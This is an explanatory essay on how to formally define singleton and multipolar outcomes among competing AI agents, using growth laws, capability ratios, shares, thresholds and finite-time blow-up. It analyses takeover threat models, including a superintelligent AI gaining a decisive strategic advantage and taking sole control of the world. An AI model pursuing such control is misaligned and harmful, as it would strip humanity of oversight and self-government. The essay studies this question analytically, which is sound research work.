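# Formal definitions of singleton and multipolar outcomes among competing AI agents

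## What a singleton is and what a formal definition needs

In writing about the long-run future, a singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In a multipolar outcome, there are several agencies at the top, and none controls the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this sense of "singleton" in the early 2000s, and people now use it mostly in debates about artificial intelligence. A developer, state or AI system that pulls ahead of the rest might end up controlling the world, or it might remain one power among many, trading and clashing with the others much as states and companies do today.

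The difference affects which problems matter most. According to Ben Hoffman's *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts arguments about advanced AI by their assumptions, getting an AI's values right might be the only problem that matters if that AI will make all the decisions. If several agents share power, institutions that keep them cooperating may matter more.

Most of this argument runs in ordinary prose. Some of it uses equations, and the equations track something other than what Bostrom defined.

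### Control and capability

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005; journal publication 2006), Bostrom describes a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He gives this agency two powers: it can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

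The domain has to include everyone who could interfere. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

Within those limits, almost any arrangement qualifies. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that no other entity could threaten or thwart. He also allows for a singleton that forms by agreement, through a self-enforcing moral code. A singleton can contain huge numbers of people with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might be nearly invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background rules. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

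Whether an agency is a singleton does not depend on how intelligent or large it is. A world republic could be a singleton even if its member states were all equally strong. Conversely, an agent with a thousand times the capability of its nearest rival is not a singleton if that rival can still destroy it, or if the agent could take over but never has. Greater capability may lead to control, but that claim requires a separate argument.

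Bostrom connects the two with the term "decisive strategic advantage", which he introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) distinguishes having such an advantage from using it. A leading power may never gain a large enough advantage, and one that does must still choose to form a singleton. Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely than a human organisation to make that choice, because the things that hold people back would restrain it less.

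Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the book, debated whether the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One reader thought it could have done so by striking Soviet cities and then building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. On either view, measuring who was ahead would not have settled who would rule, because the United States either had a decisive advantage and declined to use it, or was the only state with the world's most powerful weapon and still lacked a decisive advantage.

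The advantage also depends on everyone else's position. As the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now, and domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a tighter version, in which the holder has "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". This is closer to a condition that one could write down and check. But if "countermeasures" means defences, it captures only the first of Bostrom's powers, since two states with perfect defences would both meet the condition without either ruling the other.

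"Multipolar" has had less attention than "singleton". Bostrom's 2005 note uses the word in passing, for a world where opposing agencies have significant powers. In Hoffman's essay, a multipolar scenario is one where several agents each control some resources, which makes the present world multipolar, though perhaps not stably so. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) splits the category into an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems and a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many. For formal purposes, the simplest convention is to call an outcome multipolar whenever no single agent becomes a singleton under the definition in use. Every outcome is then either a singleton or multipolar, and changing the definition of a singleton also changes what counts as multipolar.

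Hoffman assumes that a singleton, once formed, lasts forever, while a multipolar world may later become a singleton. (Bostrom says only that a singleton might last forever.) On Hoffman's assumption, one could declare the outcome permanent as soon as a singleton formed, but never while the world was still multipolar, because a singleton might form later. A proof that several agents remain therefore has to state for how long.

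### What has to be added

None of these definitions is yet precise enough to prove theorems about. A modeller first has to list the agents, which are the actors whose capability the model tracks: an AI system, a developer together with its systems, or a state. The rule for counting agents can determine whether an outcome is a singleton before the model is run. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of one model. Hoffman assumes that agents with the same goals coordinate well enough to count as one, so the million copies are a single agent. By that rule, a whole planet of identical AIs is a singleton, but if each running copy counts as an agent, the same planet is extremely multipolar.

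A formal definition also needs a measure of capability, a single positive number S for how much an agent can achieve at a given time. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's book, objects that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence or for the effort that increases it. The choice of scale matters because it can reverse the verdict on whether a leader is pulling away. Suppose two agents' capabilities grow as e^(2t) and e^t. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is e^t, which grows without bound. On a logarithmic scale, like the one engineers use for loudness, the same agents score 2t and t, so the leader is always exactly twice as capable.

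Recent modellers often avoid this problem by measuring computational efficiency, which has real units. It is the amount of AI labour that a given stock of computing hardware yields. But Toby Ord says in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this produces a model of an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion, though he thinks it may serve as a lower bound.

Once the agents and a scale are chosen, the modeller needs a growth law, an equation that gives the rate of capability growth from the present level of capability, and a rule for how the agents affect each other. They might grow in isolation, compete for the same chips, sell each other services, copy each other's discoveries or sabotage each other's data centres. Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* shows that the choice of rule can change the outcome. On the usual argument,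 an AI that improves itself gains a compounding lead and ends up in sole control. Hoffman replies that this works only if self-improvement is the fastest route available. If an AI could improve faster by trading with the rest of the economy, its progress would rise and fall with everyone else's.

Finally, a formal definition needs a test to apply to the resulting paths. The test could be whether the leader's capability ratio to every other agent grows without bound, whether the leader's share of some total approaches the whole, or whether an attack can land before a defence is ready. These tests can give different results for the same paths. Suppose two agents both double in capability every year, and one is always a thousand times as capable as the other. The larger agent holds 99.9% of their combined capability, which looks like domination, but the ratio stays at a thousand. If the smaller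 agent also has a missile that the larger one cannot stop, neither number is a measure of who controls what.

### The growth law

The equation that recurs through this literature is

S' = S^p

where S' is the rate at which capability is growing at a given moment and p, the growth exponent, is a fixed number. In words, the speed of improvement is the present level of capability raised to some power. When capability doubles, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of 2^p: about 1.4 if p is one half, exactly 2 if p is 1, and 4 if p is 2. What happens over time depends on where p lies.

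- p below 1: capability keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls.
- p equal to 1: the percentage growth rate is constant, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- p above 1: the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, and the equation sends capability to infinity at a finite date.

Ord writes the same law with a constant in front of the power to set the pace. For a single agent, a suitable unit of time makes the constant equal to 1. He also warns that economists adopted the power form for convenience, because it covers many patterns of growth with one adjustable number. Nobody has derived it from how AI research works.

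Bostrom's 2014 book reaches this law from an equation stated in words. The rate of change in intelligence equals "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading group, describes this equation as "true by definition", which seems right. It has no content until someone specifies how effort and difficulty change as the system gets smarter.

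Bostrom gives two examples of how the difficulty of improving a system might change with its capability, S. In both, the system does all the work of improving itself, so effort equals S. If the difficulty stays constant, capability grows exponentially, which is S' = S^p with p = 1. If the difficulty falls in proportion as capability rises, p = 2. Hoffman adds a case where the difficulty rises in step with capability. Effort and difficulty then cancel, so p = 0 and the system gains the same amount every year. In general, a difficulty proportional to S^(1-p) gives S' = S^p. An exponent above 1 therefore means that improvements get easier to find as a system advances, and an exponent below 1 means that they get harder.

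In the book's numerical example of the faster case, outsiders at first supply a steady effort and the system's capability doubles every 18 months. The system then starts to contribute too, and once its effort matches the outsiders', the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Just before 18 months from that point, capability has risen a thousandfold, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity. Bostrom offers this as an illustration and expects physical limits to prevent infinite growth.

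Benthall works out the pessimistic counterpart, in which effort and difficulty both rise linearly with intelligence. Growth then settles to a steady linear rate, and there is no explosion. He adds that Bostrom does not mention that difficulty might rise with intelligence. That is unfair to Bostrom's book, which discusses diminishing returns at some length, including for brain emulations, though neither of its two worked equations includes diminishing returns.

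Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what return an AI gets from reinvesting its cognitive gains in further gains. He compares this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, whose behavior depended on k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron went on to produce. A reaction dies out if k is below 1. The Chicago pile doubled its output every two minutes when k was 1.0006. Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI in the same way, by whether they predict a "fizzle", a "combustion" that resembles the steady growth of the world economy, or an "explosion".

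The constant k sets the pace of growth, while p determines whether that pace changes. A pile with a constant k above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so its growth is exponential and p is 1, whether the interval is two minutes or a tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky's report includes a larger exponent in a thought experiment about computer chips. Human researchers have doubled computing speed roughly every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on the computers, they would think twice as fast after one doubling, so the next would take 9 months, then 4.5, and the total would never exceed 36 months. If v is computing speed, ordinary exponential growth makes the rate of progress proportional to v, and researchers working v times as fast multiply that rate by v again. That gives v' = v^2, or p = 2. (If the researchers speed up continuously instead of in steps, the limit drops from 36 months to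 about 26, which suggests that the date is not very reliable.) Yudkowsky uses the example to make the qualitative point that research ought to go much faster once its products speed up the researchers, and does not offer it as a forecast.

Both derivations arrive at an exponent of 2. This agreement is weaker support than it might seem, because both start from the 18-month doubling of Moore's Law and let the product feed back into the producer.

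These equations also have only one capability variable, S. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) has separate variables for compute, data, energy and capital, but it too tracks a single capability. That variable could represent one AI or the world's entire AI industry. Yudkowsky asks whether either "an AI" or "a global population of AIs" could go critical. If the curve describes the whole population, even extremely fast growth could end with one agent or many.

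To derive a winner from his growth model, Bostrom has to add a second project. In his example, each project takes nine months to go from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months ahead, so it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while the follower won't drive most of its own improvement until month 15. Bostrom concludes that the leader has a decisive strategic advantage. The growth curve accounts for the acceleration, but the six-month lead and the follower's failure to copy anything from the leader are separate assumptions. If either assumption fails, two projects on the same curve could finish at the same time.

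## Defining a singleton by the ratio of capabilities

In May 2026 Langley, a single author, self-published a paper that defines a singleton by capability alone. Under the paper's Definition 2.5, agent j is a singleton if

S_j / S_i → ∞ for every other agent i,

where the limit is at the end of the interval on which the model's equations have a solution. An agent that meets this condition is a ratio singleton. The extra word keeps it apart from a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which has to be in control.

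Langley uses the definition to state theorems about agents that compete for shared resources. Langley, blogging about the project as ninjahawk in *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, calls a single dominant agent "the inevitable long-run attractor" wherever agents can recursively improve themselves. That claim is stronger than any the paper makes, and it goes well beyond Definition 2.5, which is only a statement about fractions.

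### What the definition requires

A ratio goes to infinity if, for every number, there is a date after which the ratio stays above that number. The leader is eventually more than a thousand times as capable as each rival, later more than a million times, and so on. The ratio is still finite at any given date.

There can be at most one ratio singleton, since two agents cannot each outgrow the other. It doesn't matter which agent starts ahead, and the follower can keep growing. In the earlier example, where capabilities grow as e^(2t) and e^t with t in years, the follower's capability nearly triples every year, but the leader is still a ratio singleton.

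Those two paths continue forever, so the limit is taken as time goes to infinity. Other equations have solutions only up to a finite time. Suppose two agents both follow S' = S^2, one starting at 2 and the other at 1. Their capabilities are then 1/(0.5 - t) and 1/(1 - t). The leader is 6 times as capable as the follower at time 0.4, about 51 times at 0.49, and about 501 times at 0.499. As time approaches 0.5, the leader's capability goes to infinity while the follower's approaches 2. The leader's solution does not extend past time 0.5, so the limit of the ratio as time goes to infinity is undefined. Langley's wording avoids this problem by taking the limit as time approaches the end of the interval, whether that end is finite or infinite.

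*Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (Iyer, 2024) handles the same difficulty in a random model by counting growth events instead of time. Infinitely many events occur before a blow-up, so one can still ask which agent eventually leads. Iyer argues that if the agents are companies, their total wealth may be capped, and what matters is how the competition develops before resources run out.

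### What is left over

Langley's paper has no matching definition of a multipolar outcome. If the term covers every outcome without a ratio singleton, it includes quite different worlds, since it requires only that each agent have at least one rival over which its lead does not go to infinity.

In some worlds, the ratio between any two agents' capabilities stays bounded. For example, if two agents' capabilities follow S' = S^p with p = 1/2 and start at 100 and 1, the leader is 100 times as capable at the start, 3.6 times at time 18 and 1.2 times at time 198, and the ratio keeps falling towards 1. A world where one agent always stays exactly 1,000 times as capable as the other belongs to the same class because its ratio is also bounded, even though it never falls.

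In other worlds, two agents keep pace with each other while the rest fall further behind. Suppose three agents have capabilities 2e^(2t), e^(2t) and e^t at time t. The first is always twice as capable as the second, so neither is a ratio singleton. But by time 10 the first is about 44,000 times as capable as the third, so the third may be little better off than it would be under a singleton.

The lead can also alternate forever. For example, two laboratories might both start with a capability of 1 and take turns making breakthroughs. The first multiplies its capability by 10, the second by 100, the first by 1,000, the second by 10,000, and so on. The first laboratory is then 10 times ahead, 10 times behind, 100 times ahead, then 100 times behind. The ratio eventually exceeds any given number but keeps falling back below 1, so it has no limit and there is no ratio singleton. There is also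 no ratio singleton if one laboratory always leads but its lead repeatedly grows very large and then shrinks to almost nothing.

A well-studied random model shows when some of these outcomes occur. In the version that Oliveira (2018), in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, analyses, balls arrive one at a time, and a bin that already holds n balls gets the next one with probability proportional to n^p. There is an equivalent version in continuous time, where a bin with n balls gains balls at an average rate of n^p. This is the growth law S' = S^p with luck added. Its long-run behavior depends on p:

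- p above 1: after some point a single bin gets every ball. The other bins stop growing, so the winner is a ratio singleton.
- p above one half and up to 1: every bin keeps growing, but one of them eventually takes the lead for good.
- p at or below one half: the lead changes hands for ever.

When p is below 1, the bins' shares of the balls even out over time. At p = 0.75, for example, a permanent leader's percentage lead shrinks toward zero. At p = 1, the shares settle at random fractions, so the leader keeps its advantage but its ratio stays finite. Langley's test classifies both cases as multipolar. That seems right when the lead is tiny, but the classification doesn't record that one bin is permanently ahead.

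The bins all follow the same rule, so which one wins depends on luck and the starting position. Oliveira finds that, when p is above one half, a head start matters once it is comparable to the square root of the number of balls. With p equal to 1 and 10,000 balls already in two bins, a bin with a lead of ten wins slightly more than half the time, while a bin with a lead of several hundred almost always wins.

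Leads that alternate "for ever" may alternate very slowly. If p is one quarter and one of two bins starts with a clearly larger fraction of the balls, the wait before the other overtakes it grows as the cube of the starting number of balls, so ten times as many balls means about a thousand times the wait. If p is one half, the wait grows exponentially. Someone watching such a race for any realistic time would probably conclude, wrongly, that the leader would stay ahead permanently.

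These classes don't depend on what caused the agents' capability ratios. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* sorts outcomes by cause, so it separates two scenarios that could have the same ratios. In its "multipolar" scenario, a treaty or some other outside factor stops the agents from reaching a decisive strategic advantage, though a singleton might still form later. In its "ecosystem" scenario, limits on performance leave a network of interdependent agents that nobody can shut down.

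### Shares of the total

An alternative is to call an agent a singleton if its share of everyone's combined capability goes to 1. Iyer's term for this, in the literature on balls and bins, is "weak monopoly". (Full monopoly is stricter: only one agent's value goes to infinity. The agents with e^(2t) and e^t fail that test, since both grow without limit.)

For a fixed, finite number of agents, the share definition and the ratio definition are equivalent. Dividing the combined capability by the leader's gives

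total / S_j = 1 + the sum of S_i / S_j over all the other agents.

If the leader's ratio to each rival goes to infinity, every term in that sum goes to zero. Since the number of terms is fixed, the sum also goes to zero, and the leader's share goes to 1. Conversely, if the share goes to 1, the sum goes to zero, and since all its terms are positive, each of them does too.

The argument holds only if the number of agents is fixed. If there are N agents and the leader is R times as capable as each of the others, its share of total capability is R/(R + N - 1). When R is 1,000, that share is 99.1% with ten agents but 0.1% with a million.

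Krapivsky and Redner work out a natural example of this in *Organization of Growing Random Networks*. Their network gains one node at each step, and the new node links to one existing node, with a higher chance of choosing a node that already has many links. If this bias is strong enough (an exponent above 2, where the exponent plays the role of p), a single hub receives all but a finite number of the links. After t steps the network has about t links, and so about 2t link-ends. The hub holds about t of these, and nearly every other node holds only the one it arrived with. The hub's ratio to any other node therefore grows without bound, while its share tends to one half. If new nodes arrived faster than the hub grew, its share could even fall towards zero.

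The hub is a singleton by ratio but not by share, because a ratio compares the leader with each rival separately, while a share compares it with all of them together. The share is the better guide if the small agents could act as a bloc; otherwise the ratio is. The choice of measure matters for AI because developers can copy software cheaply and the number of agents could grow very quickly.

### Thresholds

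Unlike a limit, which nobody can observe, a threshold can be checked at a given date. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay on whether economic growth alone could bring a decisive strategic advantage, uses the benchmark of the leading country producing over 99% of global output. At 99%, that country produces 99 times as much as all other countries combined.

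An economy can reach 99% of world output while output is still finite, even in a model where output eventually becomes infinite. The essay illustrates accelerating growth with a formula equivalent to S' = S^p with p = 2. If two economies start with 60% and 40% of world output and both follow this formula, the larger one passes 99% after its output has grown about 200-fold, by which time the smaller one has roughly tripled. This happens just before the date when the formula gives infinite output, so a modeller who distrusts the formula near that date has reason to distrust the 99% result as well.

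The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two blocs of countries competing in advanced AI, and uses both a threshold and a definition. The threshold, "DEA-100", is a 100-fold gap in income per head between the leader and the follower within the simulated period. A 100-fold gap in total output would be almost identical to Forethought's benchmark, since it would give the leader 99% of the two blocs' combined output. But because DEA-100 is measured per head, a leading bloc with a tenth of the follower's population could reach it while producing only ten times as much in total, or 91% of the combined output.

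Sytsma states that DEA-100 only classifies simulation runs. A decisive economic advantage itself is a regime in which the leader's advantages reinforce themselves, so the gap widens. In the simplest version of the model, the gap in AI quality and the gap in how widely each bloc uses AI both tend to close on their own, but each also widens the other. The gaps grow if the product of the two feedback strengths is larger than the product of the two closing rates. For example, if the gaps would close at rates of 14% and 20% a year, the product of the closing rates is 0.028. The leader's advantage then fades if both feedback strengths are 0.1 (a product of 0.01) and grows if both are 0.2 (a product of 0.04).

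By this definition, a bloc that is 1% ahead can already have a decisive advantage and one that is 50 times ahead can lack it, because the definition depends on whether the ratio grows without limit, not on its current size. Sytsma measures gaps as differences in logarithms, so if the gap between two blocs widens without limit, the ratio of their capabilities goes to infinity and the leader is a ratio singleton. But Sytsma notes that if the follower's catching up intensified as the gap grew, the blocs would instead converge towards "a very large, but finite, gap". A leader whose advantage levelled off at a million to one would pass almost any threshold but would not be a ratio singleton.

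The opposite mismatch is just as easy to produce. If two agents start with equal capabilities and one grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster, the faster one is a ratio singleton, but it needs nearly 700 years to become twice as capable as the other and about 4,600 years to hold 99% of their combined capability. The limit may therefore have no bearing on any century that people care about. But crossing a threshold can be temporary, since a country that held 99% of world output in one decade could lose that share in the next. A useful forecast would give both a threshold and how long the leader stays above it.

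### Being ahead and being in charge

The case for ratios is largely practical. Output and computing power have units that cancel in a ratio, which addresses part of Benthall's complaint that Bostrom's book measures intelligence without units. A ratio also requires no account of motives. Bostrom's definition requires asking whether an AI that could take over would do so, and it isn't clear how to put that in an equation. Ratios also permit proofs, which are hard to imagine for a definition based on who collects taxes. In the balls-and-bins model with a general feedback function f(n) instead of n^p, as long as f stays above some positive number, one bin takes every ball from some point on exactly when 1/f(1) + 1/f(2) + ... has a finite sum.

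Another argument for Langley's definition, and perhaps the best, is that with an unbounded ratio the modeller doesn't have to choose how large a lead an agent would need to take control. Nobody knows how large that lead is, but whether it is a hundredfold or a billionfold, a ratio singleton will eventually have it.

This works only if the lead required for control is a fixed number. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* gives a reason to doubt that. To outmanoeuvre other agents, an agent has to predict what they will do, and the computation needed for many such problems rises exponentially with the number of variables. Extra computing power then gives only a logarithmic improvement, so a secure advantage would require an exponentially large lead. As a crude illustration, suppose that beating a defender of capability D takes an attacker of capability 2^D. From time 10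 onwards, let the defender's capability be t and the attacker's be t^2. The ratio between them is t, which grows without limit, so the attacker eventually counts as a singleton by the ratio definition. But at time 20 the attacker has a capability of 400 and needs about a million, and the shortfall keeps growing, so it can never win.

A large ratio is therefore not sufficient for control, and a weak rival might also have a weapon that the leader cannot stop. A large ratio isn't necessary either, as Bostrom's world republic of equal states illustrates. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* also describes how a modest lead could be enough. An agent gains resources by chance, and for a while its advantage is close to decisive. If it can turn that into a decisive strategic advantage before the others catch up, it gains permanent control. It might then let the others grow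 as fast as it does, and the capability ratio would stay at two or three forever.

Sytsma describes a decisive economic advantage as a capacity to dominate, which is distinct from the political intent to do so. Meeting Langley's definition doesn't establish even that capacity without a further premise about attack, defence or dependence.

### When agents lead at different things

All these definitions assume that one number can represent an agent's capability. Langley concedes that capability has many dimensions and that different agents may lead on different ones. The way a modeller combines these dimensions can therefore determine which agent counts as the singleton.

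*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* defines capability as an aggregate of performance on many tasks. The modeller may choose any aggregation rule that is continuous and never lowers the total when performance on some task improves. This choice can determine whether there is a singleton, even when the agents' performance stays the same. Suppose the first agent's performance grows as e^(2t) in research and e^t in persuasion, while the second agent's grows as e^t in research and e^(2t) in persuasion. If the modeller uses a weighted geometric mean, with weight w on research and 1 - w on persuasion, the ratio of the first agent's capability to the second's is e^((2w-1)t). The first agent is a ratio singleton if research has a weight of 51%, and the second agent is if it has 49%. At 50%, their capabilities are always equal. If the modeller instead uses a weighted sum with positive weights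 on both tasks, the ratio stays bounded and the outcome is multipolar.

Real comparisons already depend on which capability is measured. A companion post to Sytsma's report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when a Chinese laboratory under US export controls appeared to match the leading American models through efficiency rather than equal computing power. The American lead had nearly disappeared in what the models could do, but not in computing power. The post distinguishes convergence in frontier capabilities from convergence in economic outcomes. For this reason, Sytsma's model keeps separate gaps for technology, deployment, hardware and capital, though it still adds some of them into a single income gap. A leader with ten times better technology and a follower that deploys its AI ten times as effectively have equal incomes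 in the model if they have the same capital per head.

Dependence between countries is harder to capture with any weighting. Forethought's essay acknowledges that it treats output as a single quantity, although growth requires many distinct products and no country makes all of them. For example, without trade in semiconductors, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about making chips. The essay responds that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, their shares would not change. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the leader loses proportionally no more than anyone else.

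*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an article in *Science*, takes the objection further by arguing that intelligence is inherently social and plural. On that view, future progress will come from systems of many people and AIs working together, and giving each AI its own S would miss the capability of the system as a whole. That may well be right about single models. A ratio singleton would still be possible, because one such system could outgrow another, but the modeller would have to count the whole system as the agent.

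A stricter definition would remove the dependence on weights by requiring the leader's ratio to go to infinity on every task separately. Any weighted sum or weighted geometric mean would then give the same result. But a single exception, however trivial, would make the outcome multipolar. An agent whose ratio to every rival went to infinity in science, industry and war would still fail the test if one rival kept pace with it at chess.

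## Divergence in the limit and blow-up in finite time

A leader can become a ratio singleton in two ways. Its capability ratio to the follower can grow without bound while staying finite at every date (divergence in the limit), or it can become infinite on a particular date (finite-time blow-up). Langley's definition treats these alike, but the difference matters if we ask when the leader becomes a singleton, change the scale or cap capability.

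The simplest model for comparing divergence in the limit with blow-up in finite time has two agents that don't affect each other. Each agent's capability S grows according to the same law, S' = S^p. The agents differ only in starting capability, which is a for the leader and b for the follower. A model of agents that compete for resources would need more equations.

### Three cases

Dividing both sides of the growth law by S^p and integrating gives, for any p other than 1,

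S(t)^(1-p) = S(0)^(1-p) + (1 - p)t

So S^(1-p) changes at a constant speed, and the speed is the same for both agents.

If p is below 1, S^(1-p) rises forever. With p = 1/2, for example, the square root of each agent's capability goes up by half a unit per unit of time. Both agents gain the same amount, which eventually far exceeds the difference between their starting points, so the ratio tends to 1. The follower catches up only in relative terms, though. In the earlier example with p = 1/2 and starts of 100 and 1, the ratio falls from 100 to 1.2 by time 198, while the difference grows from 99 to 1,881.

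If p is exactly 1, each agent's capability is S(0)e^t, and the ratio stays at a/b forever.

If p is above 1, then 1 - p is negative, and S^(1-p) falls until it reaches zero at time

T = S(0)^(1-p) / (p - 1)

A negative power of S can only reach zero if S becomes infinite, so T is the date of the blow-up. An agent that starts with greater capability blows up sooner. When the leader's capability becomes infinite, the follower's is still finite, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's becomes infinite. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* gives the same date as an upper bound for any agent that grows at least as fast as S^p, so the blow-up doesn't require the growth law to hold exactly.

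With p = 2, the solution is S = 1/(1/S(0) - t). Suppose the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.44 | 2 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.908 | 917 | 10.9 | 84 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) | infinite | 11 | infinite |

More than halfway to the blow-up, the leader's advantage has grown only from 10% to 22%. The ratio doesn't reach 2 until time 0.82.

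The follower's final figure of 11 comes from the formula ab/(a - b) and depends heavily on how far ahead the leader starts. When the leader blows up, the follower is at 101 if the leader started 1% ahead, but only 2 if the leader started with twice the follower's capability. The ratio is infinite in every case, so it doesn't show whether the follower's capability has grown a hundredfold or only doubled.

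### A fixed lag

One fact explains all three cases, and it holds for any growth law S' = f(S) that both agents share, provided that f is positive and smooth. The follower, starting at b, takes some time L to reach the leader's starting point, a. From then on, it starts from the same place as the leader did and obeys the same law, so it repeats the leader's path exactly, L later. L is the lag. If S(t) is the leader's capability, the follower's is S(t - L), and

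ratio = S(t) / S(t - L)

The ratio is therefore the factor by which the leader has grown during the last lag. Its logarithm is L times the leader's average percentage growth rate over that period, continuously compounded. If the growth rate eventually exceeds every bound, so does the ratio. If the growth rate is constant, the ratio is constant, and if the growth rate falls to zero, the ratio falls to 1. With S' = S^p, the percentage growth rate is S^(p-1), which rises if p > 1, stays constant if p = 1 and falls if p < 1.

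Suppose the follower is always six months behind the leader. If the leader's capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times as capable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists this effect among the dangers of AI systems that build better AI systems, because a wider capability gap over a rival a few months behind makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

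The lag stays fixed only if the two agents follow the same growth law. Suppose instead that both grow exponentially from the same starting point, one at 3% a year and the other at 2%. The ratio of leader to follower is e^(0.01t), which grows without bound but takes about 460 years to reach 100. By then the follower is where the leader was 153 years earlier, and the lag is still growing.

Biologists have studied what happens when agents grow at different speeds for other values of p. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, give solutions for populations of self-copying molecules that obey S' = kS^p, where each type of molecule has its own constant k. The field has names for the three cases:

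- p below 1 is "survival of everybody". The ratio tends to a finite number that depends only on the constants. With p = 1/2, a type with twice the constant ends up four times as common, whatever the starting numbers.
- p equal to 1 is survival of the fittest. Any difference between the constants eventually outweighs any head start.
- p above 1 is "survival of the common". A head start can outweigh a higher constant.

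The last case matters most for arguments about AI. With p = 2, the blow-up comes at time 1/(k × S(0)). An agent that starts at 3 with k = 1 blows up at time 1/3, while an agent that starts at 1 with k = 2 would blow up at time 1/2. The second agent is more efficient and would have won under exponential growth, but here it loses because it started too far behind.

Karev and Koonin report that nearly all artificial replicators that chemists have studied in experiments, typically short strands of DNA or RNA, fall in the "survival of everybody" class, because the products of copying slow further copying. This shows that self-copying alone doesn't produce a winner, though it isn't evidence about AI.

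### Acceleration without a blow-up

With S' = S^p, a common growth law produces either a blow-up or a ratio that stays bounded. Other laws fill the gap between them. Ord considers the general law S' = f(S) and finds the condition for a blow-up by adding up how long each small gain takes. At capability S, a gain of dS takes a time dS/f(S). The time needed to reach infinite capability is therefore

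T = ∫ dS / f(S), taken from S(0) to infinity

S blows up in finite time if f is positive from the starting value upward and this integral is finite. For f(S) = S^2 and a starting value of 1.1, the integral is 1/1.1, the blow-up date in the table above. For f(S) = S, the integral is infinite, so exponential growth never blows up in finite time.

Growth is superexponential under a weaker condition, that the percentage growth rate f(S)/S rises without bound. Ord's example of a law that meets this condition but does not blow up is

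S' = S log S

Its percentage growth rate is log S, which has no upper limit. But the integral of 1/(S log S) is log log S, which also has no upper limit, so reaching infinity takes forever. The solution is S(t) = S(0)^(e^t), and if both agents start above 1, the ratio between them is

(a/b)^(e^t)

With starts of 2.2 and 2, the ratio is 1.1 at time 0, about 2 at time 2, 6.8 at time 3, 182 at time 4 and 1.4 million at time 5. It passes every number eventually, but it is finite at every date. (An agent that starts below 1 shrinks, because log S is then negative. The law therefore depends on the unit of capability, whereas changing the unit in S' = S^p only changes the pace.)

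Laws of this kind lie in a narrow band. Multiplying S log S by log log S, then by log log log S, and so on, still gives no blow-up, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 causes blow-up in finite time. Ord thinks that these laws would matter little if feedback were continuous, but that they become the more likely form of superexponential growth once each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

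He also gives an example of growth that someone watching real data could easily mistake for the run-up to a blow-up. Suppose that a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t^2), with t in months, and would stay finite at every time t. By the lag formula, a leader three months ahead of its rival would be about 23 times as capable after one year and about 850 times as capable after two.

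The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones made the same distinction earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates increase without bound but are finite at any time, while in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They note that writers who predict a date for "the singularity" don't always mean the same event. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge appears to have predicted a Type II explosion, while Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 appears to describe a Type I.

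In their Type II example, AI replaces all the people in research. In its simplest form, the stock of ideas, A, obeys A' = A^(1+φ) with φ above zero, which is the growth law above with p = 1 + φ. The blow-up still occurs in a fuller version where research also needs capital, which has to accumulate. With the constants simplified, the product of the growth rates of ideas and capital is A^φ. Ideas grow faster than capital, so their growth rate exceeds the square root of that product, A^(φ/2). A' is therefore greater than A^(1+φ/2), and because that exponent is above 1, A blows up in finite time.

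In the Type I example, machines do all the work of producing goods, and technology improves at a steady exponential rate. The growth rate of output then contains a term proportional to the level of technology, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

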